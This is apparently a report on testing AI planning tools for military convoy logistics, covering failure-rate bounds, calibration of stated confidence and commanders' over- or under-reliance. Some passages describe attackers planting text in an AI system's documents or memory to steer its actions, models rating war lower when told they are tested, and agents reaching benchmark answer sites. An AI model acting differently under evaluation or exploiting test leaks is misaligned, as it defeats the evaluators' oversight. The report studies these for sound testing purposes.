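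Testing becomes impractical when the required failure rate is extremely low. Aviation regulators want catastrophic failures to be rarer than one in a billion flight hours. By the rule above, showing this takes three billion hours without a failure, or more than 340 years of continuous running on a thousand computers. Ricky Butler and George Finelli made this argument in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). They argued that having several teams write the program separately and combining the versions' outputs by vote doesn't solve the problem, because nobody can show by testing that the versions fail independently.

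Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion the same year, in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. If nobody knows anything about the failure rate beforehand, a program that has run for some time without failing has only about an even chance of running as long again. After fifty supply runs without a failure, the chance of another fifty without one would be about 50%. To claim a better chance, testers need other evidence, such as a mathematical proof about the program, which an optimiser can sometimes supply but a language model currently can't.

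A planning tool rarely needs a failure rate as low as one in a billion, because people review its plans and most bad plans don't end in catastrophe. One in 1,000 is a more realistic target, and a computer can quickly run 3,000 trials to test for it. Even that rate may be too high for a widely used tool. If NATO's 10,000 Maven users each asked for one plan a week, about ten of those plans would be bad.

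The harder problem is that the rule of 3/*n* depends on premises that planning often violates.

### Independent trials on realistic cases

A tester could reach 3,000 trials by running thirty scenarios a hundred times each. These would not be 3,000 independent trials, because a tool that handles a scenario well once will probably do so again. A standard correction for *m* runs per scenario is

effective trials = *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*r*)

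where *r* is the correlation between runs of the same scenario. If *r* is 0.5, the 3,000 runs are worth about 59 independent ones, and the upper bound is 5% instead of 0.1%. The more consistent the tool, the less each repeat adds.

The remedy is to use more scenarios and fewer repeats. Each *WARBENCH* scenario took three to five hours of checking and expert annotation, so 3,000 of them would take 9,000 to 15,000 hours, or between five and nine years of one person's work, which a defence ministry can staff. Software can also produce variants with little effort by changing distances, loads and deadlines, but the variants will lack anything the original scenario left out, such as rain at a ford.

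The test cases must also resemble those the tool will be used on. A difference between the two, called distribution shift, can reverse a result. In Payne's games, Claude Sonnet 4 won every open-ended crisis but only a third of those with a deadline, while GPT-5.2 won no open-ended crises but 75% of those with a deadline. Someone who tested only open-ended games would have chosen the wrong model for crises with a deadline. The effect was smaller but still substantial in *WARBENCH*, where Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.94 in open or desert terrain and 0.80 in cities.

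Testers can reduce the problem by recording real staff requests and drawing test cases from them at random. This gives a fair estimate of the average failure rate but still covers rare cases poorly. If 4% of convoys face a damaged bridge, as in the earlier example, 3,000 random cases will include about 120 of them. Even if the tool gets all 120 right, its failure rate on damaged bridges could still be as high as 2.5%. Testers can fix this by adding more damaged-bridge cases, and can do the same for any other group they know about. However, their records come mostly from exercises and past operations, so the test cases may not be representative of requests in a future war.

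### Recognising a failure

A trial counts as clean when graders find no failure, even if they missed one. If they miss a share *m* of the failures, the upper bound rises from 3/*n* to 3/(*n*(1 − *m*)), so missing half of them doubles the bound. Making this correction requires first measuring *m* by giving the graders plans with known faults.

*WARBENCH* includes a small check of this sort on legal judgements. Five language models judged 27 cases and agreed with human experts 88.9% of the time when given detailed checklists from military lawyers, and 71.1% of the time without them. The published percentages imply that, even with the checklists, the models missed about 16% of the violations. That miss rate would raise the bound only from 3/*n* to about 3.6/*n*, but 27 cases are too few for the figure to be reliable.

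The same judges also wrongly marked 6.2% of compliant decisions as non-compliant. At that rate, a tool that always complied would trigger about 186 false alarms in 3,000 trials, and people would have to check each one.

These problems are smaller when a failure has a clear definition. Software can check bridge limits, fuel and travel times with almost no errors, so failure rates for these parts of a plan are already measurable. It is much harder to measure how often a tool recommends an unwise plan, because the four planners who graded MA-Bench often disagreed even about single requirements. A low failure rate on fuel and bridge limits is still useful, as long as nobody presents it as the failure rate of the whole plan.

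### A model that stays the same

If the supplier replaces the model after 3,000 trials without a failure, those trials tested a product that the staff no longer uses. Pan and colleagues say that evidence is no longer valid when the model, its documents or its tools change, and that testers should repeat the affected tests. The prompt is also part of the system, so adding even one well-meant sentence to it can invalidate earlier results.

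A headquarters can guard against changes to the model by keeping one version and running it on its own computers. It then goes without improvements, including repairs to known faults, and the same input can still produce different outputs. Rabanser and colleagues found variation even with the randomness setting at zero, which they attribute to causes such as rounding in parallel calculations and server load. The information the model receives also changes, since new maps, reports and databases arrive every day.

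The alternative is to accept updates and rerun the tests automatically. This takes little effort, but if the scenarios stay the same, developers may tune the tool until it passes them. The results then no longer show how it handles new problems. Testers therefore need a reserve of scenarios that the supplier never sees.

### An enemy who chooses the inputs

Random trials measure how often a tool fails when nobody is trying to make it fail, but an enemy will look for the inputs that work best against it. If one input in 10,000 triggers a serious fault, a test of 3,000 random cases has about a 74% chance of missing the fault, and an enemy who discovers it can use it every time. The failure rate in use then depends on what the enemy knows, so the 3/*n* upper bound from random trials no longer applies.

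For the convoy, the attack could be a false report that the ford is passable or a forged update to the bridge's load limit. Pan and colleagues cite experiments in which attackers planted text in an AI system's documents or memory that later steered its actions. Rabanser and colleagues deliberately excluded such attacks from their tests. The contradictory reports in *WARBENCH* give some idea of the danger, but they were placed at random, and a deliberate deception would probably do more harm.

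Ministries can hire teams to attack the tool and find faults that can be fixed before an enemy exploits them. If a team's attacks fail, that doesn't put an upper bound on the tool's failure rate, because the enemy may be cleverer or have more time. Restricting who can add reports and requiring a second source for anything that would change the route limit what an attacker can do, even if nobody predicted the attack. These measures don't help when the enemy deceives both sources, for example by staging traffic across a ford it has mined.

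### Behaviour under test

Finally, the tool must behave in tests as it does in use. A language model might not, because its output depends on everything in its prompt, including any sign that the situation is a test. This is rarely a concern with a truck, which can't detect a test unless somebody has rigged it to.

*Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment* (Chupilkin, 2026) measured how telling models they are being tested affects their willingness to start a war. Twenty models rated that willingness from 0 to 100 in 32 scenarios, ten times each. In half the runs, the prompt began with the sentence "You are tested for alignment with human values". With that sentence, the average rating fell from 20.7 to 7.3, and it fell for every model. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview's rating fell from 26.8 to almost zero.

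The sentence also changed which facts mattered most. The probability of success had the largest effect on 17 of the 20 models without the sentence, but civilian casualties had the largest effect on 12 when it was included. An evaluator who used the sentence would have misjudged both how warlike the models were and which facts influenced them most.

None of this shows that the models were hiding anything. The sentence mentions both human values and a test, and the experiment can't separate their effects. The sentence is also much more obvious than the clues in a typical evaluation, though subtler clues do exist. When Princeton's researchers checked their own GAIA tests, they found file paths that contained the benchmark's name and many cases in which an agent went straight to a website that held the answers. They have since blocked these routes, but other benchmarks may have similar leaks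 that nobody has looked for.

Testers can compare runs with and without an announcement, as Chupilkin did. They can also make test problems look like ordinary staff work, which removes the clues they know about. A more convincing method is to run the tool alongside a staff on real problems, recording its plans without using them. The tool then receives the same inputs it would in use, which also avoids distribution shift for now. But at ten convoy problems a day, collecting 3,000 trials would take 300 days, and by then the supplier would probably have replaced the model.

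## Calibration of the system's stated confidence

Suppose the convoy tool prints "87% confident" beside Route A. A commander who needs a 95% chance before risking the bridge would reject the route, and one who needs only two-thirds would take it. Both would assume that 87% is the chance the convoy gets through, but the figure could be the probability of at least four different things.

| What 87% could mean | How a staff could test it |
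|---|---|
| The plan is valid | Check many plans marked 87% against the doctrinal tests and see whether about 87% pass |
| The plan is the best of those offered | Have judges or a simulator compare all the options, since a convoy takes only one route |
| The plan will succeed | Record what happens to the plans that commanders carry out |
| The tool would recommend it again | Run the same problem many times and count |

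These probabilities can be far apart. If the tool picks Route A in 87 runs out of 100, the figure accurately describes the tool's choices, but the bridge may still be too weak. Route B may be almost certainly valid but unlikely to be the best option. *When Planning Fails Despite Correct Execution* (2026) defines miscalibration in planning as an agent's unwarranted confidence, based on partial information, that its plan is feasible. That is close to the first meaning in the table, but a supplier could just as easily mean one of the others, so a staff should ask which.

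### Calibration and discrimination

A confidence score is calibrated if its figures match what happens: of recommendations given 80% confidence, about 80% prove correct. To measure this, testers collect *N* recommendations, each with a stated confidence *c* and an outcome *y*, which is 1 if the recommendation was correct and 0 if it was wrong. They sort the recommendations into bands of similar confidence and calculate the expected calibration error:

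ECE = Σ (*n_b*/*N*) × |*ȳ_b* − *c̄_b*|

Here *n_b* is the number of recommendations in band *b*, *ȳ_b* is the share of them that were correct, and *c̄_b* is their average stated confidence. A perfectly calibrated tool scores 0.

The Brier score needs no bands. It is the average squared gap between confidence and outcome:

Brier = (1/*N*) Σ (*c_i* − *y_i*)²

The Brier score is the average squared difference between a tool's stated confidence and the outcome, which is 1 if the recommendation was correct and 0 if it wasn't. Lower scores are better, and a tool that states 50% confidence in every recommendation scores 0.25. If a recommendation has probability *p* of being correct and the tool states confidence *c*, the expected score is *p*(1 − *c*)² + (1 − *p*)*c*², which is lowest when *c* = *p*. A tool therefore can't improve its expected score by exaggerating its confidence.

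Discrimination is how well the confidence score ranks correct recommendations above incorrect ones. The usual measure is the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen correct recommendation has a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen incorrect one, with ties counting as half. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

Three invented tools show how these measures come apart. Each drafts 100 plans, of which 70 are valid.

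| Tool | Stated confidence | ECE | Brier | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | 70% for every plan | 0 | 0.21 | 0.50 |
| Overconfident | 95% for the 70 valid plans, 85% for the 30 invalid ones | 0.29 | 0.22 | 1.00 |
| Informative | 90% for 60 plans (54 valid), 40% for the other 40 (16 valid) | 0 | 0.15 | 0.79 |

A tool that gives 70% confidence to each of 100 plans, 70 of which are valid, is perfectly calibrated but does not help tell good plans from bad. A commander who needs 95% confidence would reject all 100, and one who needs two-thirds would accept all 100, including the 30 invalid ones. More generally, Simeone (2026) notes in *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification* that a predictor is calibrated even if it ignores everything it observes and always gives the overall average.

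The overconfident tool has the worst calibration error, but it would be the most useful of the three once testers noticed that 85% always means "invalid". Testers with a record of graded plans can correct such figures by fitting a curve from stated confidence to observed frequency, a method called Platt scaling. This correction doesn't help the flat tool, because that tool gives good and bad plans the same number.

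The calibration error also depends on the choice of bands. The 0.29 above comes from using bands ten points wide. With bands twenty points wide, 85% and 95% fall into the same band and the error drops to 0.22, although the tool has not changed. A buyer who sees only "ECE below 0.25" in a contract should ask how wide the bands were.

### Where the number comes from

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and calculates a probability for each one. Multiplying these gives the probability of the exact text. This is a poor measure of confidence in a plan, because "take the northern detour" and "use Route B" are the same recommendation but split the probability between them. *ECUASn* (Estienne, Ernst and colleagues, 2026) shows that a user who wants to make the best choice between accepting and rejecting an answer needs the total probability of all answers with the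 same meaning. Alternatively, the user can ask the model whether its answer is true and use the probability of the word "True". Both methods need access to token probabilities, which suppliers of closed models often withhold.

Stated confidence is simpler because the user just asks the model for a number. This works with any model, but the number is only generated text, like the rest of the answer.

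The remaining method is to run the problem several times, group the answers by meaning and report the share in the largest group. This measures whether the tool would repeat its recommendation, and people use it as a stand-in for whether the recommendation is correct. The repeated runs multiply the computation needed, and a mistake the model makes every time receives a high confidence score.

The best way to measure a model's confidence seems to depend on the task. On trivia questions, Estienne and colleagues found that token probabilities separated right from wrong answers better than stated confidence did, with AUROCs of 0.86 to 0.92 against 0.66 to 0.85 across four models. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) found the reverse in *Last Step Matters*, which tested long research tasks, mostly involving web searches. In all fifteen combinations of five models and three benchmarks, confidence stated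 at the end of the task beat every token-based measure, with an average AUROC of 0.85. Agreement among eight runs usually did slightly worse than stated confidence. Planning from a packet of orders and reports is probably more like the research tasks than like trivia.

The same experiment shows that the timing of the question matters. Halfway through a task, no measure averaged above 0.60. The agents kept dropping one line of search for another, so their confidence at that point was often in an approach they later abandoned. Showing the convoy tool's confidence while it was still working would be close to useless, even if the final figure were good.

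### How well current models do

Some models are well calibrated on multiple-choice questions. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Yang et al., 2026) tested 15 models on 200 questions with four options each. Guessing at random and reporting 25% confidence gives a Brier score of about 0.19, where lower is better. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored 0.103, and a single human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question scored 0.105. But five of the models did worse than random guessing at 25% confidence, and the worst scored 0.367.

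The results are much poorer when the model has to produce something. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) gave three models 100 software problems to fix. Another agent running the same model then reviewed each fix and estimated the chance that it worked. *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues, 2026) had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra pick open mathematical conjectures, estimate its chance of resolving each one, and then try.

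| Task | Model | Average confidence | Success rate | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software fixes | GPT-5.2-Codex | 73% | 35% | 0.58 |
| Software fixes | Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% | 0.51 |
| Software fixes | Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% | 0.55 |
| Open conjectures | ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra | 62% | 10% | 0.71 |

The model's stated probabilities implied that it would resolve about 54 of the 87 open conjectures, but it resolved 9. The probabilities were still of some use for choosing where to spend effort, since the model resolved 4 of the 17 conjectures to which it gave at least a 75% chance, and 5 of the other 70. With only nine successes, the strength of this pattern is quite uncertain.

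The mathematics result probably overstates the model's general overconfidence, because the model kept only problems to which it gave at least a 50% chance. Selecting the highest estimates favors those that are too high by accident. The same bias arises when a planning tool recommends the option it rates most likely to succeed. Suppose that three routes each have a 70% chance of success, and that the tool independently estimates each at 60% or 80% with equal probability. The estimates are right on average, but the highest of the three will be 80% seven times out of eight, so the estimate for the recommended route averages 77.5% when its true chance is 70%. Testers should therefore check calibration on the recommended plans, since a check on all the drafts would miss this bias.

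For the software fixes, the weak discrimination is more worrying than the overconfidence. Platt scaling could reduce GPT-5.2-Codex's calibration error from 0.42 to 0.01, but it leaves the ranking of the fixes unchanged, so the AUROC would stay at 0.58, which is not far above chance. The corrected reviewer would be close to the flat tool in the invented example.

Kaddour and colleagues got better calibration when they told the reviewer to look for bugs instead of checking that the fix was correct. The calibration error fell from 0.42 to 0.30 for GPT-5.2-Codex and from 0.37 to 0.24 for Claude Opus 4.5. In one case, the ordinary reviewer gave a plausible one-line fix an 85% chance of being correct. The bug-hunting reviewer found that a later step would discard the new data and put the chance at 25%, and the fix had failed. Claude's AUROC also rose from 0.55 to 0.64, though with 100 tasks that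 could be chance. A staff could try the same approach on Route A by asking the tool why the convoy might not arrive.

Their results also bear on Hill and Blair's proposal to have several AI systems cross-check each other. Before any work began, the three models made the same forecast of a task's success in 87% of cases. They agreed because all three were overconfident, and their shared forecast was right in only 13% of those cases.

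Newer models have improved unevenly. Rabanser and colleagues found that calibration had improved noticeably in recent agents, especially the Claude models. Discrimination had generally improved on the airline tasks but not on the web research tasks, where some of the latest models did worse. According to *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol stated about 98% confidence when answering questions but was right about 82% of the time. Claude Fable 5 was close to calibrated when the evidence was clean and mildly overconfident when it was buried. A staff's evidence is usually buried in a packet of documents.

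*Blind Spots* (Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary, 2026) found that two small models overestimated their own success more than a large one did. The models predicted their success on command-line tasks before starting. The large model, GLM-5.2, was overconfident by 13 to 15 percentage points, and the small models by 22 to 41. On one task, GLM-5.2 and a small Qwen model both predicted an 88% chance of success, but GLM-5.2 succeeded in 26 of 32 attempts and the Qwen model in none.

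Confidence seems easier to calibrate when a system chooses from a supplied list, as a commander does with three routes. Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026), in *Reading Right, Acting Wrong*, tested fast models that pick an agent's next action from a set of options. Excluding two very weak systems, the calibration error ranged from 2.6% to 26.6%, and the best-calibrated system had a built-in calibration step. One model was overconfident, averaging 98% confidence with 79% accuracy, while another was underconfident, averaging 51% confidence with 78% accuracy.

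A plan, however, is a chain of such choices. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) shows that calibrated figures for the steps don't guarantee a calibrated figure for the whole plan. Suppose a route has three legs and the tool correctly gives each a 90% chance of being open. If the legs fail independently, the whole route is open 73% of the time. If the same flood would close all three, it is open 90% of the time, and if no two legs ever fail on the same day, 70%. The three 90% figures alone don't determine which of these is right.

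### Letting the tool abstain

If confidence separates good plans from bad ones, the tool can use selective answering, in which it answers only when its confidence exceeds a threshold and hands other problems to the staff. Coverage, *φ*, is the share of problems the tool answers, and selective risk, *R*, is the error rate among those answers. Raising the threshold usually lowers both.

The right threshold depends on the cost of abstaining. If a wrong plan costs 1 and an abstention costs *γ*, the average cost is

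*Rφ* + *γ*(1 − *φ*)

If the informative tool above answers everything, it has a 30% error rate and a loss of 0.30. If it answers only at 90% confidence, it covers 60% of problems with a 10% error rate. With *γ* = 0.2, the loss is then 0.1 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.14, compared with 0.20 for sending every problem to the staff. With the flat tool, any threshold accepts all of its plans or none.

How much harm the system does by abstaining depends on how much time is left. At eight in the morning, the staff can still plan the convoy by hand, so an abstention does little harm. At a quarter to twelve, it may leave the commander with no plan at all, and a plan with a stated confidence of 60% may be better than nothing. A confidence threshold that a supplier fixes in advance can't be right in both cases.

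Selective answering works well with some models. Li, Krishnan and Padman had software query one model again, with a summary of the facts it had extracted, whenever the model's confidence was below 0.7. Accuracy rose from 79% to 93%, with a second query in 38% of cases. The same threshold would have done little for the software fixes, because 62% of the confidence estimates for failed tasks were 70% or higher across all the methods Kaddour and colleagues tried.

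A tool can also achieve a low error rate by answering only the easy problems. If it abstains on every problem that involves a damaged bridge, a staff that knows this can plan for it, but a staff that relies on the tool to save time will get the hardest problems back with less time to solve them. The error rate of a tool that can abstain is therefore incomplete without its coverage (the share of problems it answers), preferably for each kind of problem.

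### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction works with any model. For travel times, it produces a range as follows:

1. Take a model that predicts travel times.
2. Choose a score for how far an outcome is from the prediction. Here it is the difference in minutes, ignoring the sign.
3. Calculate the score for past convoys that the model did not learn from. Suppose there are 99.
4. Sort the scores and take the 95th smallest. Suppose it is 70 minutes.
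5. For a new convoy, report the predicted time plus or minus 70 minutes.

If the new convoy comes from the same population as the old ones, its error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. It therefore has a 95% chance of being among the 95 smallest, in which case the range contains the true time. This holds even if the model is bad, though a bad model produces wide ranges.

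The tool predicts 5 hours for Route B and 4.5 for Route C, and both predictions meet the deadline. When the ranges are included, a convoy on Route C arrives by 17:40, but one on Route B could arrive as late as 18:10. Simeone shows that a cautious decision maker can reasonably choose the option with the best worst case within such a range. If the range has a 95% chance of containing the truth, the result has the same chance of being no worse than that worst case. This guarantee doesn't limit the harm in the other 5% of cases, which might be a convoy ten minutes late or a truck stuck in the ford.

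The guarantee fails under distribution shift, for instance if the 99 past trips were on dry roads and the new one follows a flood.

Even when the cases match, the 95% is only an average, as Aaron Roth warned at the National Academies workshop, and the range can be right much less often for small groups. Calculating a separate range for each group could help, but, as Roth pointed out, the groups of interest often overlap. If the margin is 60 minutes for night convoys and 120 for flooded roads, it is unclear which applies to a night convoy on a flooded road. Treating every combination as its own group soon becomes impractical, since ten yes-or-no features produce 1,024 combinations and most will have hardly any records.

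Roth's proposed fix is an algorithm that takes a list of groups, which may overlap, and learns from cases as they arrive. Within each group, the share of ranges that contain the truth approaches 95%. The algorithm doesn't need a separate set of held-back cases, so it can learn from all the data, and Roth said it can tolerate shifts that nobody anticipated. This answers much of the criticism, but the guarantee holds only in the long run. The algorithm has to see some outcomes from flooded roads before it can correct its margins for them, so those margins may be wrong for the first convoy after a flood.

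### When nobody agrees which plans are correct

Calibration error, the Brier score, AUROC and conformal prediction all require a known right answer. For a whole plan, the right answer may depend on who is grading. Suppose the tool gives 80% confidence to each of 100 plans, and one experienced planner accepts 80 of them while another accepts 60. The tool is perfectly calibrated by the first planner's standard but overconfident by 20 points by the second's. A majority vote only partly helps, because planners sometimes split evenly, as they did on MA-Bench.

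Random grading mistakes also distort the result. If a tool is right 90% of the time and gives 90% confidence, but the grader gets one verdict in ten wrong at random, the measured accuracy is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82%. A well-calibrated tool then looks overconfident by eight percentage points.

Errors in tasks and grading distort measured calibration in practice, even when the tasks seem to have clear answers. Estienne and colleagues found that automatic grading of trivia answers was often wrong, so they graded 455 answers by hand, which greatly affected the ranking of the systems. Rabanser and colleagues dropped 24 of 50 airline tasks in which earlier researchers had found errors, and calibration improved markedly on the rest. Li, Krishnan and Padman checked the choices that their simulators had marked as wrong. For the fast models, 5% to 42% of these choices were as good as the official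 answer, depending on the system and the simulator. For the stronger model GPT-6.1, the share reached 96% in one simulator. As tools get better, more of their apparent overconfidence may therefore come from flaws in the answer key.

The system's stated confidence could be redefined as a forecast of expert opinion, so that 87% means that 87% of qualified planners would accept the plan. A panel of planners can test that directly, and disagreement among them becomes part of the measurement. Such a forecast is useful, but it is not the probability that the plan will succeed.

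### Comparing tools that give different answers

Estienne and colleagues argue that it is a mistake for a ministry to choose between two planning tools by their confidence scores unless the tools give identical answers. AUROC, calibration error and the Brier score for confidence all use a tool's own right and wrong answers as test data. Tools with different answers are therefore in effect scored on different tests, and one may score better only because its mistakes are easier to spot.

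In their trivia results, the small model Qwen3.5 9B had an AUROC of 0.92 using token probabilities, and Gemini 2.5 Flash had 0.86. But the Qwen model got 25% of the questions wrong and Gemini only 6%. A buyer who went by AUROC would have chosen the model with about four times as many errors.

The argument also applies to the rankings in *ConfidenceBench* and to the differences in AUROC between models reported above. It doesn't undermine the finding that a given model is overconfident, because that finding depends only on the model's own confidence and success rate.

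Estienne and colleagues propose a family of metrics, ECUAS, based on what happens when someone uses the confidence to decide. The user rejects an answer if its stated chance of being wrong exceeds the cost of rejecting it. Since that cost varies from user to user, the metric averages the resulting losses over all possible costs. A parameter *n* sets how much weight each cost gets. When *n* is 1 and there are many possible answers, the formula reduces to something simple:

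ECUAS₁ = Brier score + error rate

This gives about 0.38 for the Qwen model and 0.12 for Gemini. Lower is better, so Gemini, which is usually right, now ranks above the Qwen model.

For high-stakes uses, they recommend *n* = 0, which penalizes confident mistakes much more heavily. The penalty for a wrong answer with confidence *c* is then (1 − *c*) + ln(1/(1 − *c*)), which is about 1.2 at 50% confidence, 2.2 at 87% and 4.6 at 99%.

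This is an improvement for comparing tools, and the argument behind it seems correct. But it assumes that users will act on the figure as decision theory recommends, and in its simplest form it treats all wrong answers as equally bad, although losing a convoy is worse than delaying one. The metric allows other penalties, but somebody has to choose them. It also requires a judgment of whether each plan was correct. A ministry that can estimate what it loses by abstaining may do better to use that estimate in the simpler formula for selective answering.

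### Which parts of a plan can be calibrated

The single figure of 87% combines predictions a staff can check within a day with judgements it may never be able to check.

| Part of the plan | Evidence about outcomes | Calibration today |
|---|---|---|
| Travel time and fuel use | Every convoy produces a figure | Possible for roads and loads like those in the records |
| Weather | Every forecast meets the actual weather within days | Possible |
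| Bridge or ford holds | Failures are rare, and commanders avoid doubtful crossings | Weak without engineering evidence |
| Enemy ambushes the convoy | Few cases, and the enemy adapts | Very limited |
| Plan is valid | Software can check some tests; planners disagree about others | Possible for the parts that software can check |
| Plan is the best one offered | Nobody sees the routes not taken | Not possible from real outcomes |

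Travel time and fuel use are good candidates for calibration because the outcome is a number that arrives quickly and that nobody disputes. A depot that recorded its predictions alongside the actual figures could have usable ranges after about a hundred convoys. Weather forecasters have compared their probabilities with outcomes for decades, and Stagg's Monday forecasts before D-Day were a smaller exercise of the same kind. The planning tool should copy the forecaster's probability instead of generating its own, since a record of good forecasts is evidence only of the forecaster's reliability.

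The bridge is harder, because the staff will never have hundreds of collapses against which to check a stated 5% risk.

A tool could reflect these differences by giving separate figures with their sources. For Route C, it might print a 95% range for the arrival time, from 15:20 to 17:40, and note that the range comes from 99 trips on dry roads. For the ford, it could omit the percentage and note only that nobody has measured the depth since last night's rain.

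## When commanders rely on a recommendation

Even when a tool's failure rate and calibration are well known, a commander can still accept its bad recommendations or reject its good ones. Both mistakes have killed people. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) gives the example of the Patriot missile system, whose automated tracking and identification failed in two accidents in 2003. Three people died, partly because established practice was to leave the system on its automatic settings. In 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner with 290 people aboard. According to *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected its output.

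### Two error rates

Over-reliance is the share of wrong recommendations that a person accepts, and under-reliance is the share of right ones that the person rejects. Suppose a planning tool makes 100 recommendations, 90 right and 10 wrong, and four reviewers each go through all of them. The table gives their average results.

| Reviewer accepts | Wrong ones let through | Right ones lost | Agreement with the tool | Correct decisions |
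|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 10 | 0 | 100% | 90% |
| 95% of right and wrong alike | 9.5 | 4.5 | 95% | 86% |
| 90% of the right, 30% of the wrong | 3 | 9 | 84% | 88% |
| 84% of right and wrong alike | 8.4 | 14.4 | 84% | 77% |

The reviewer who accepts 95% of both good and bad plans does no better than someone discarding one plan in twenty at random. The third reviewer can tell good plans from bad ones fairly well, but no one could learn this from the agreement rate, because the fourth reviewer agrees with the tool equally often and accepts almost three times as many bad plans.

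The share of correct decisions can also mislead. The reviewer who accepts everything scores highest because the tool is right 90% of the time. The third reviewer makes 12 mistakes instead of 10, but nine of those are rejections of good plans, which may only mean spending time drafting another. The third reviewer does better if acting on a bad plan does more than 9/7, or about 1.3, times as much harm as rejecting a good one. The harm is almost certainly above that threshold for a convoy that might lose trucks at a bridge.

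Researchers don't always measure both over-reliance and under-reliance. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments on reliance. Sixteen reported the accuracy of final decisions and thirteen reported over-reliance, but only eight reported under-reliance. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) describes under-reliance as understudied and potentially just as harmful as over-reliance.

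Trust questionnaires are no substitute for measuring reliance. The third and fourth reviewers might both rate their trust in the tool at four out of five, even if they rely on it differently. *Is That Clear?* (2026) cites research in which features of the task changed how much people relied on an AI without changing how much they said they trusted it.

### Calibrated trust

The standard account of calibrated trust is John Lee and Katrina See's *Trust in Automation*, a 2004 paper in the journal Human Factors. Lee and See treated trust as an attitude and reliance as a behaviour, a distinction that recent work such as *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) still uses. People can rely on a tool they distrust, as an officer might when there is no time to plan by hand.

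Lee and See describe trust as calibrated when it matches what the system can do. Otherwise, people trust the system too much and use it where it fails, or trust it too little and ignore it where it works. They also describe the resolution of trust, which is how finely trust follows differences in the system's ability. If a commander applies the convoy tool's overall success rate to dry roads and damaged bridges alike, that trust is calibrated on average but has poor resolution, which can lead the commander to accept right and wrong recommendations at the same rate.

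This kind of calibration belongs to the person. A tool can print perfectly calibrated percentages and still have a user who ignores them.

### Cadets and civilians

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on automation more than it deserves. Horowitz and Kahn ran the largest experiment on it in a military setting, with 9,000 members of the public in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants judged from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it belonged to their own side or the enemy. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten timed rounds. In most of these they gave an answer, received a recommendation and could then change it. The adviser was either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and the instructions described it either as extensively tested or as still undergoing tests. Whatever the description, the advice was wrong about half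 the time.

People changed their answers in 23% of the rounds with advice. When the advice came from the AI, the predicted rate was 20% for those with the least background in AI, 25% for those with a moderate amount and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI. They may well be right, but these rates combine switches to right answers with switches to wrong ones. Participants also averaged only 2.65 correct answers out of five during practice, barely better than chance, so many of them had good reason to listen to an adviser they believed had been tested.

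In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same test to 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point and compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had been to university. This time they separated good advice from bad and counted only the easier rounds, in which a careful look was enough to find the right answer. When the AI was wrong, cadets switched to its answer in an estimated 8.3% of rounds and civilians in 18.2%, after adjustment for age, sex, practice scores and attitudes to AI. Yet the cadets' average trust score was slightly higher, at 0.61 against 0.59 on a scale from 0 to 1, so anyone who had only the questionnaire would have expected them to follow bad advice a little more often.

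Counting only switches understates how often people end up agreeing with a wrong recommendation, because some had already made the same mistake. Cadets got 77% of the practice rounds right. If they did equally well in the timed rounds, they ended up agreeing with the AI in about 31% of the rounds in which it was wrong. They had already chosen the wrong answer in 23% of those rounds and switched to it in 8%.

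Raees and Papangelis's review includes two measures that address this problem. Relative AI reliance is the share of wrong first answers that people correct after receiving right advice, and relative self-reliance is the share of right first answers that they keep after receiving wrong advice. On the same assumption, relative self-reliance was about 89% for the cadets and about 65% for the civilians, who got 52% right in practice.

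The figures for under-reliance are less useful. Kahn and colleagues report that cadets rejected correct AI advice in 44% of trials and civilians in 45%, and they infer that whatever protected cadets from bad advice did not make them more willing to take good advice. But the 44% is a share of all trials with AI advice, and only about half of that advice was correct, so the figure would mean that cadets rejected almost nine in ten correct recommendations. The study probably counted everyone who didn't switch answers as rejecting the advice, including cadets whose first answer was already right.

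None of the participants was a commander, and the cadets were in their early twenties. The cadets also took the test three years after the civilians and differed from them in more than training, so the results don't show that West Point's teaching caused the difference. Identifying an aircraft within ten seconds is also much more like selecting a target than choosing a plan.

### People need to find out when the tool was wrong

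A conversation with a language model gives a person more to judge than a one-word verdict on an aircraft does, but it also gives the model more chances to persuade. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with language models as advisers. Participants answered 30 short questions, mostly about physics, probability and logic, then discussed five of them with an adviser for up to five minutes each and could revise their answers. The researchers instructed some models to argue for the right answer in every early conversation and others to argue for the wrong one.

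When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, the helpful model persuaded them 67% of the time and the unhelpful one 21%. Without that feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, though Jones and colleagues treat the two models as equally persuasive. Participants' trust started high and fell only when they saw evidence of mistakes. In another of the experiments, participants accepted advice from a language model 83% of the time and from a human 65% of the time.

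The questions were deliberately hard. Students in a preliminary test got only 47% of them right, although each had two possible answers. A logistics officer knows far more about roads than these students knew about the puzzles, so the officer should be harder to mislead.

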